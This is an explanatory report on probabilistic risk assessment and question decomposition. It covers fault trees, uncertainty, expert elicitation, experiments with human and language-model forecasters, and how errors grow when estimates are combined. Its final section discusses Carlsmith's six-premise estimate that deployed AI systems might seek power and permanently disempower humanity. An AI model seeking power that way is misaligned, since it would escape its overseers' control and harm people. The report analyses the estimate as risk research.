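# Breaking a Risk into Parts: What the Method Can and Cannot Say About New, High-Consequence Technologies

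## How a risk is split into parts and turned into a number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an engineering method for estimating how likely a complex system is to fail and how much damage the failure would do. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, assign each a probability and a consequence, and add up the results. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants, where a 1975 US reactor safety study made it standard. Analysts have since applied it to spaceflight, terrorism and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence.

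PRA is an elaborate form of decomposition, which means estimating a hard quantity by splitting it into parts, estimating each part and recombining the estimates. People do this because they have few or no past cases of the whole event to count. No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, for example, so there is no yearly rate to look up. But specialists know something about how hard it is to obtain the material and how often a border detector would notice it. Similarly, a power company that has never had a meltdown may have a long record of pumps that failed to start.

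### The definition of risk

Even specialists have had trouble defining "risk." Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author define it.

Much of the field still uses the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that to ask about a risk is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets. Boyer's (2018) overview of PRA at NASA lists the same three questions, and Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis as computing the probabilities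 and consequences of failure scenarios.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". It gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for one certain death, but hardly anyone would treat these as the same risk. They preferred to rank the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one down. This produces a curve that gives, for any level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk, though decision makers tend to ask for one. They also added a category called "other" to the list of scenarios, with its own probability, to cover those nobody has thought of.

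### Fault trees and event trees

To find the scenarios and show how they hang together, analysts draw two kinds of diagram.

An event tree works forward from a starting event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the probability of that outcome given everything that has already happened on the path. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a tree that starts when terrorists acquire fissile material. The group then may or may not manage to process the material, build a weapon and use it. Each path from the starting event to a final outcome is one scenario.

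A fault tree works backward from one failure, the "top event", to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for its staff and contractors, builds these trees from two basic connections, called gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all the inputs occur. For instance, a plant loses all its onsite direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. A valve, for example, may be closed when it should be open because the hardware broke, someone made a mistake, or a test left it that way.

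Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. An event tree for a reactor accident might contain the branch "backup power fails", and analysts can use a fault tree for the backup power system to calculate that branch's probability. The same approach applies to security. The National Academies suggest a fault tree with a successful attack on a nuclear plant at the top and possible causes below it, such as a forced breach of the fence or the radicalization of an employee.

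Neither diagram needs numbers. Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which analysts can evaluate quantitatively if they wish, and that it covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible. The analyst has therefore used a good deal of judgement before anyone writes down a probability.

### Combining the probabilities

The rule for AND gates, and for any path through an event tree, is multiplication. For two events,

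P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A longer chain works the same way, as long as each new factor is conditional on everything before it. For example, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards without putting the first one back is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.0045, because after the first ace is drawn, only three remain among 51 cards. Using 4/52 twice would give 0.0059, about 30% too high. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only when the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other.

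For OR gates it is easiest to start from the opposite case. At least one of several events happens unless none of them does. If the events are independent, the chance that none happens is the product of the chances that each fails to happen, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short. If a system has ten critical parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, and any one failure brings it down, the chance of a breakdown is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Simply adding the ten probabilities gives 10%. Engineers often do just that, since for small probabilities the sum is close to the true value and errs on the high side.

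*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as the product of three terms: the frequency of the events that start a sequence, the probability that the sequence then runs to its end, and the resulting harm.

In an invented case, an attacker makes two attempts a year on average and must complete three steps each time.

| Step | Chance of success, given success so far | Chance of getting through this step |
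|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.02 |

One attempt in fifty succeeds. At two attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years on average. The chance of at least one success in a given year is a little lower, about 3.9%, because the average of 0.04 counts the occasional year with two successes twice. (This treats the attempts as arriving at random at a steady average rate, which gives 1 − e^(−0.04). With exactly two independent attempts every year, the OR rule gives 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.)

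Suppose each success costs $100 million. The expected harm is then $4 million a year, but about 96 years in 100 would cost nothing, and the others would cost $100 million or more. Multiplying frequency by cost loses this information, which Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep.

The 0.4 in the last row applies to attackers who have already completed two difficult steps, and who are probably more capable than most of those who tried. An expert who pictures a typical attacker when asked about the third step will estimate the wrong probability, and the error will not be visible in the final result.

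### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts call uncertainty from chance variation aleatory. Even someone who knew for certain that 2% of attempts succeed could not say whether the next one will. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, such as whether the true figure is 2%, 0.5% or 10%, is called epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, explain the difference by the effect of more data. More wind measurements will improve an engineer's description of how variable the wind is, but they will not make it less variable.

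Their worked example shows why the difference matters for a risk number. A structure has an average strength of 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and carries an average load of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 0.27%. That figure is exact only if the four inputs are. If the average strength were 45 instead of 50, which a small set of test samples might not rule out, the same formula would give 1.0%, nearly four times as much. Li and colleagues point out that when the inputs are uncertain, the failure probability becomes a range, or a distribution over possible values, instead of a single value.

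Analysts have some choice in where to draw the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure itself. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, more pragmatically call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On that view, an analyst with no access to intelligence reports could treat the attacker's 0.2 at the first step as aleatory, while a colleague with access might treat it as epistemic.

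Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something would happen over many repetitions, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst can then state a probability for each possible frequency, for example 90% confidence that no more than one attempt in twenty succeeds.

### Where the inputs come from

For ordinary equipment, the inputs come largely from records. Kaplan and Garrick describe an analyst who wants to know how often the turbine at a particular power plant will trip (shut itself down). The analyst makes a starting estimate from general engineering knowledge of the turbine and the history of similar plants, then updates it with the plant's own history using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The starting estimate matters less as the plant accumulates years of operation.

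New or very rare dangers have no such records, so analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that people use it when they must make critical decisions but data are absent or uninformative. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five versions for use in health care. One of them, which Murray and colleagues also follow, is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), the organisers recruit a diverse group, whose members clarify the questions and privately write down a best estimate and a range for each. The members then compare their answers with everyone else's and discuss the differences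 with a facilitator. They make further estimates, which the organisers combine.

These procedures exist because experts, like other people, tend to be overconfident. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists overconfidence as a bias that formal elicitation should counter. In the survey reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the true figure 75% of the time, but the ranges contained it less than half the time. Deaths and infections were well above what most of the experts had predicted. Laypeople did worse, including the most numerate of them. The survey was informal and lacked the feedback and discussion of a protocol like IDEA, so it probably overstates how overconfident experts are in careful elicitation. Still, its results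 are a good reason not to treat an expert's stated range as the real margin of error without a record of how that expert's earlier ranges turned out.

Kaplan thought that analysts should ask experts for evidence, never for opinions. They should write down exactly what happened in each case, get the group to agree on the list, and use Bayes' theorem to turn the list into a probability. This is attractive when the list is long, but a short list leaves a very wide range of plausible probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate.

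### Monte Carlo simulation

When each input is a range, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation to work out the range of the result. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The recorded results show how widely the result could vary.

In the three-step example, suppose the analysts think the first probability is between 0.1 and 0.3, the second between 0.15 and 0.35, and the third between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible product is 0.0045 and the highest is 0.0525, nearly twelve times as large. The simulated answers will fall between these limits, most of them well away from either end.

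The draws can never fall outside the ranges the analyst entered. If the third probability is really 0.8, or if the attacker has found a way in that takes two steps instead of three, a million more draws will not reveal the error. Monte Carlo simulation carries through only the uncertainty that was put into it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a related point in its guidance on uncertainty in PRA, which divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input values, and PRA software routinely carries it through to the result. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent some part of the plant. Analysts typically pick one approach and check how much the answer changes under another. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out. Analysts can often put a bound on omissions they know about, but the NRC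 accepts that no analysis can deal with failure modes that nobody has recognised. For those it relies on safety margins, several layers of defence, and monitoring.

### Reliable risk numbers and informed estimates

Decomposition always produces a number, and the number looks the same wherever its inputs came from. The 0.02 in the example could come from thousands of recorded attempts or from three guesses. In this report, a risk number is therefore called reliable if it passes three tests.

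One is that its error is known, from data or from a track record. Suppose a pump has failed to start 12 times in 4,000 tries. Its failure rate is about 0.3%, and standard statistical methods give a range of roughly 0.15% to 0.5% for the true rate. The error is harder to establish for a whole system, because that means comparing calculated failures with real ones, and well-built systems seldom fail. The question is not settled even for buildings and bridges. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) is largely about how far calculated reliabilities can be expected to match observed failures.

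A reliable number must also be reproducible by independent teams. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. This ideal is demanding, since real teams choose which evidence to use and draw their own trees. The only way to find out whether they agree in practice is to give several teams the same problem.

Finally, the number has to remain valid once people act on it. Vesely and colleagues note that if engineers change a design because of an analysis, the new system needs a new analysis. For a pump, this takes some extra work. The attacker in the example is harder to handle, because a defender who strengthens the third step after reading the table may also change how often the attacker tries, and by what route.

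An estimate that falls short on any of these is at best an informed estimate, meaning a judgement improved by structure and evidence, whose error is not known. It can be far better than a guess, and may even be correct, but its unknown error is a problem for a regulator who sets a limit at 1% and needs to know whether an estimate of 0.5% could really be 5%. Which of the two kinds of estimate does decomposition yield, and when?

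## Experiments on whether splitting a question improves the answer

The simplest way to test decomposition is to ask some people for a number outright, ask others for the parts, and compare both sets of answers with the truth. This requires questions with known answers, so the early experiments mostly asked for figures found in an almanac.

### Almanac questions

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania up to five such questions. One asked how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969 (1.8 billion). About half the students in each class, chosen at random, answered directly. The others estimated quantities such as the US population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, the number of cigarettes a smoker smoked per day, and the number of cigarettes in a pound of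 tobacco, and the researchers combined these estimates. They scored each result by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, a measure later work calls the error ratio. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10.

Splitting the question gave better answers in 11 of 13 comparisons, equally good answers in one, and slightly worse answers in the other. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. The gain was largest where the students knew least. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent in to win a free rock concert. In one group of students, splitting it cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148, but the answers were still far too inaccurate to be useful.

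MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found that splitting helped, using 16 similar questions. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, later sorted those questions into groups. On six questions where the answer had more than seven digits and people disagreed widely, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five with smaller answers and closer agreement, splitting raised it from 1.8 to 2.3. The other five questions fell into neither group. The researchers chose the seven-digit cut-off partly because it divided the questions about evenly, so the pattern needed a new test.

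For that test they recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten new questions. They predicted that splitting would help with very large, uncertain numbers, for which most people have no feel. (They had an embarrassing example to hand. The 1975 article had printed the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the figure without querying it.)

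| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
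| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved the answers for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. Only five of the ten differences are too big to put down to chance: the improvements for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and the worsening for Argentine immigrants.

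For the six large quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong report a median reduction in error ratio of 19.78, which they call approximately a 20-fold improvement. This overstates the gain, because they subtracted the decomposed ratio from the direct one for each question and took the median difference. When the medians are calculated separately, the error ratio is about 27 for direct answers and 8.5 for decomposed ones, a threefold improvement.

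Splitting also did not produce more answers close to the truth. Over all ten questions, 9.0% of the decomposed estimates came within 10% of the true value, against 10.9% of the direct ones. People had expected about a third of their answers to be that close. When decomposition worked, it removed some of the largest errors. That is useful when a direct estimate is wrong by a factor of 90, but it would not help much in deciding whether a risk is above or below a regulator's limit.

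### When splitting works

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions under which splitting a question improves the estimate. The target must be hard to estimate directly. People must be able to estimate each part with a smaller relative error than the whole. The errors in the parts must also not be strongly positively correlated, because errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied.

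The wheat question met all three conditions. The question about presidents had easy parts, but people already knew the total well enough that there was nothing to gain from splitting it. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors in the parts were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, which the researchers had assumed everyone would roughly know, but the median answer was wrong by a factor of nearly two.

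It is hard to tell in advance which questions will turn out this way. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest first trying an important question on about 20 people and using the direct answers if they vary less than the recombined ones. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise recommends decomposition only where people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target.

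### From quantities to the chances of events

The almanac results may not carry over to risk assessments, which estimate the probability of something that may never have happened. MacGregor and Armstrong thought that very small numbers might cause the same trouble as very large ones. Their example was the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million. But they did not test any questions like this.

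The parts also differ in how familiar they are. Students know roughly how many people smoke and how many cigarettes a smoker gets through. Hardly anyone has comparable knowledge of how often a group that has stolen fissile material manages to build a weapon with it, so this part may be no easier to estimate than the whole. Some of the almanac questions did use conditional percentages, such as the share of camera-owning families who had a Polaroid, but those were shares of a population that somebody could count.

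Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, came closer to the real problem by asking 36 people to forecast real events. Some were single events and others were compound, meaning that several things had to happen together. They also asked for the separate and conditional probabilities and combined these into forecasts of the compound events. The combined forecasts were no better than the direct ones, either in calibration (whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) or in resolution (whether the forecasts separate what will happen from what will not). People also forecast compound events about as well as single ones. If that holds generally, splitting a compound event helps little, because the parts are no easier to forecast than the whole. But with only 36 forecasters,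 all untrained, the study is weak evidence about specialists.

When Lawrence and colleagues reviewed research on judgemental forecasting in 2006, they found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. Two had positive results, but both involved time series, where forecasters estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern or the effects of special events separately. They wrote that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith" that breaking a task down must help, or on the fact that it leaves a record of the reasoning. They also cited Goodwin and Wright's (1993) warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many parts that people get tired.

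The blogger niplav (2024) quotes this review in a forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, and notes that multiplying the probabilities of one-off events is very different from splitting up a time series. The post was titled *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* until a reader remarked that the evidence against the method was just as weak. Another reader pointed out that people who have to split a forecast will usually think about it for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra effort.

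The 1975 experiment provides weak evidence that this matters. Armstrong and colleagues told one group to use the full 15 minutes, whichever version of the questions they had. In that group, the median error ratio for direct answers on tobacco was 9.0, compared with 18.0 and 103.2 in the other two groups, and splitting the question reduced it only to 5.7. The researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions for this group, so the extra time may not fully explain the difference. Even so, splitting seems to help much less when the people answering directly have to take their time.

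### Tests with language models

Language models have made such experiments easier to run, because the same model can forecast hundreds of events under two different sets of instructions. A result for a model may not hold for people. But people now use models' forecasts, and controlled tests of decomposed probabilities are more common with models than with human forecasters.

niplav gave GPT-4 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had resolved after the model's training ended. In one version, the model had to give a probability and nothing else. In the other, it listed the conditions that all had to hold for the answer to be yes, gave each a probability conditional on the ones before, and multiplied them. The multiplied forecasts were much better, with a log score of −0.206 against −0.439 (closer to zero is better). niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result,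 expecting multiplication to push the forecasts too close to zero. But the direct version left the model no room to reason at all, so the comparison has the effort problem in an extreme form. niplav also suspected that the gain came from deeper thought, and guessed that a plain instruction to think step by step would do even better.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction, among others, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 questions to four models from 2024, using 38 different prompts, and fixed the analysis in advance. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

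| Instruction added to the question | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Split into key events, estimate each and combine | 0.007 worse |
| Split into components and estimate each (a "Fermi estimate") | 0.008 worse |
| Split into time periods and combine | 0.008 better |
| Reason step by step | 0.011 better |
| Start from a prior and update it with Bayes' theorem | 0.030 worse |

Only the last of these changes was statistically significant. In a second study with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues used a prompt written by experienced human forecasters, which told the models to estimate the odds of the event conditional on two or three related statements. This prompt made the forecasts clearly worse, by 0.023. The models could not look anything up, and their average scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were not much better than the score for forecasting 50% every time. A model with so little information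 about the whole question probably has little about its parts either.

Newer systems can search for information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used this material to make the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, against 0.141 without the sub-questions. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. That version also had the benefit of more research, done two days later. The final model could weigh the sub-forecasts as it liked instead of multiplying them, so the experiment tests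 whether sub-questions are useful as background, and only indirectly tests decomposition as risk analysts practise it.

The best results so far are in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, AuditForecast, first looks for a quantitative model of the question. To forecast whether a share price will pass a certain level, for instance, it can calculate a base probability from how much the price normally moves. It then lists recent developments missing from the calculation, merges or drops any that share a cause, and gives each remaining one a multiplier for the odds. A base probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so a development that doubles the odds makes them 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%.

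Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an agent that uses the same model, searches the web, and weighs the evidence in prose before giving a probability. With GPT-5.4, on 831 questions from April and May 2026, AuditForecast had the better Brier score on all three sets of questions: 0.123 against 0.134, 0.087 against 0.103, and 0.092 against 0.127. It also beat the market prices on the two sets that came from prediction markets. Extra effort probably doesn't explain its advantage over the other agent, because on a subset of 90 questions AuditForecast did better at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it made fewer searches at the two higher settings.

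Much of its accuracy, however, came from the base probability, which had good data behind it. On 369 questions about whether some value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adjusting for recent developments improved the score only to 0.094. When the researchers later checked a sample of share-price adjustments against what happened, 73% were in the right direction, but the model overstated the size of an effect much more often than it understated it. Correlated errors may also matter. In a test on 37 events, removing the check for shared causes worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, though with so few events that could be luck.

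In nearly all these experiments, somebody supplied the parts or gave instructions for finding them, but finding good parts is a skill in itself. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break down two of their questions unaided. These students did worse on both than 11 who received a ready-made breakdown, although the differences were not significant. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, studied the same difficulty in language models. They asked models which sub-questions a forecast would depend on, then had them make the forecast many times and recorded the factual points on which the forecasts disagreed. Before one college basketball game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one of the teams had forced in an earlier game. The predicted sub-questions and the actual points of disagreement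 overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had pooled all the sub-questions and redistributed them at random. This is a reason to be wary of a breakdown that a model, or perhaps a person, writes before looking closely at the problem, although the study did not test accuracy and a forecast might be accurate even with poorly chosen parts.

### Rare events

None of these experiments tested decomposition on rare events. In the full set of questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, the answer was "yes" about 29% of the time, and Cao and colleagues worked largely with share prices, cryptocurrencies, sport and entertainment. There is therefore no track record from which to work out the error of a decomposed estimate of a catastrophe, so such an estimate cannot count as a reliable risk number.

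The usual scoring methods would not be much use for building one. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, this tenfold error adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, roughly a hundredth of the difference that Bosse and colleagues found between their two methods. Counting events would work better, given enough cases. In a thousand comparable cases, a forecaster who says 1% expects ten events and one who says 0.1% expects one, but there are far fewer comparable cases for catastrophes.

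## How errors grow when estimates are combined

When an estimate has no track record, analysts have to work out its likely error from the errors in its parts. The result depends heavily on whether those errors are correlated.

### The arithmetic of a product

In the three-step example, the attacker's chances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4 multiply to 0.02. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, so that the 0.2 might really be 0.1 or 0.4. The true chance of success is 0.16 if all three are too low by that much, and 0.0025 if all three are too high, so the combined error can reach a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in either direction.

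Independent errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction, and some will partly cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the typical total error in the logarithm grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Three errors of log 2 combine to √3 × log 2, a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. The estimate of 0.02 then ranges from 0.006 to 0.066.

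| Steps, each uncertain by a factor of 2 | Combined factor, independent errors | Combined factor, correlation of 0.5 | Combined factor, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 24 | 64 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 171 | 1,024 |

(No probability can exceed 1, so the upward error is sometimes smaller than this.)

A basic Monte Carlo simulation draws each input separately, so errors in the inputs are treated as independent unless the analyst specifies correlations between them. Independence is doubtful when the same few specialists have estimated every step, because someone who overrates attackers' competence at one step will probably overrate it at all three.

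### Common causes

Correlated errors widen the range around an estimate. If one underlying factor, called a common cause, makes several steps succeed or fail together, the estimate can be wrong even if every input is correct.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1. An expert who estimates the average chance of success at each step as 0.5 is correct for all five steps, but multiplying the five estimates gives 3.1%. A skilled attacker completes all five steps with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and an unskilled one almost never does. The true chance that the attack succeeds is therefore about 29.5%, more than nine times the product of the estimates.

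The multiplication rule still works if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. By Bayes' theorem, success at the first step raises the chance that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 90%. The probability of success at the second step, given success at the first, is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Step | Chance that an attacker who has got this far is skilled | Chance of success at this step | Chance of getting through this step |
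|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 90% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Third | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.365 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.328 |
| Fifth | 99.98% | 0.90 | 0.295 |

A partial correction still leaves the estimate too low. An analyst who sees that later steps should be easier for those who reach them, and raises each probability from 0.5 to 0.7, gets 12%, less than half the true figure.

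With OR, a common cause has the opposite effect. If the five steps were alternative routes, any one of which would do, treating them as independent would give a 96.9% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure is 70.5%, because an unskilled attacker will often fail at all of them. So overlooking a common cause of this kind makes a chain of steps look too unlikely and a list of alternatives look too likely. (Steps can also work against each other. A group that buys more equipment to get through one step may be easier to catch at the next, and then multiplying the averages gives too high a figure.)

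### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that breaking an event into a long chain of steps nearly always makes it look too unlikely. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a Facebook post during the 2016 US primaries. His main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which said Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the two remaining stages.

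Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. People multiply probabilities that are not properly conditional, they forget that an event may happen in more than one way, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

He thought that even people who know the rule about conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little. Someone who watches Trump win four stages learns a lot about Trump and about Republican voters, but someone who only imagines those wins tends to still picture a weak candidate who got lucky four times.

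Another of Yudkowsky's examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's set of estimates for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. A reader of the post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be because of something like cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop a way of reviving people. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and adjusting each one for everything before it would be daunting.

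Avoiding extreme probabilities causes larger errors as the list gets longer. If no step is given a probability above 99%, the estimate for a process with 100 steps cannot exceed 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yet a routine airline flight depends on more than 100 things going right, and nearly all flights arrive. When any one item on the list is enough to cause the event, the estimate comes out too high instead. An analyst who lists 100 independent ways for a plant to fail, and puts none of them below 1%, gets at least a 63% chance of failure. The same reluctance can make an event look unlikely or likely, depending on whether the analyst lists what must go right or what could go wrong. Yudkowsky added that a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more stages.

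The Trump example is weak evidence that the bias is common. It is a single case, which Yudkowsky chose after the surprising result, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A later article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, is more careful. It allows that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015, and criticises only the claim that after winning four stages, Trump would still have had no better than an even chance at each of the remaining two. But it also quotes Yudkowsky calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

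In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that two examples do not show that the approach usually fails. He said he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his model had given a high enough probability. He also said that his figures were all conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was much more likely than the rest. He thought that building such a model makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time.

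Another reader objected that the name is ambiguous, because it could refer to the three mistakes or to any estimate with several stages. The objection seems right. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of stages, so a critic of such an estimate still has to show which input is wrong or which route to the outcome is missing.

### A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Yudkowsky and others have made the same charge against a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power for themselves and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith split the question into six premises.

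| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what gaining power would achieve | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
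| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result, about 5%, is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by the same amount gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling the values from distributions gave a narrower range, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations between premises.

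Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, that the number of premises may affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He would have added "a percentage point or two" for this last possibility. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, to see whether the number of premises mattered, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

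Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up with a combined probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. His estimate may reflect this habit, but a sound assessment could also produce 5%. Carlsmith gave reasons for his probabilities, and two of the probabilities, 80% and 95%, are well above even odds.

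Soares also gave his own estimates, 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not fully escaped the fallacy. But the drop was only eight points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. Most of their disagreement was about AI and how people will respond to it. Soares expected dangerous systems sooner, for example, and doubted that governments and companies would learn from early accidents.

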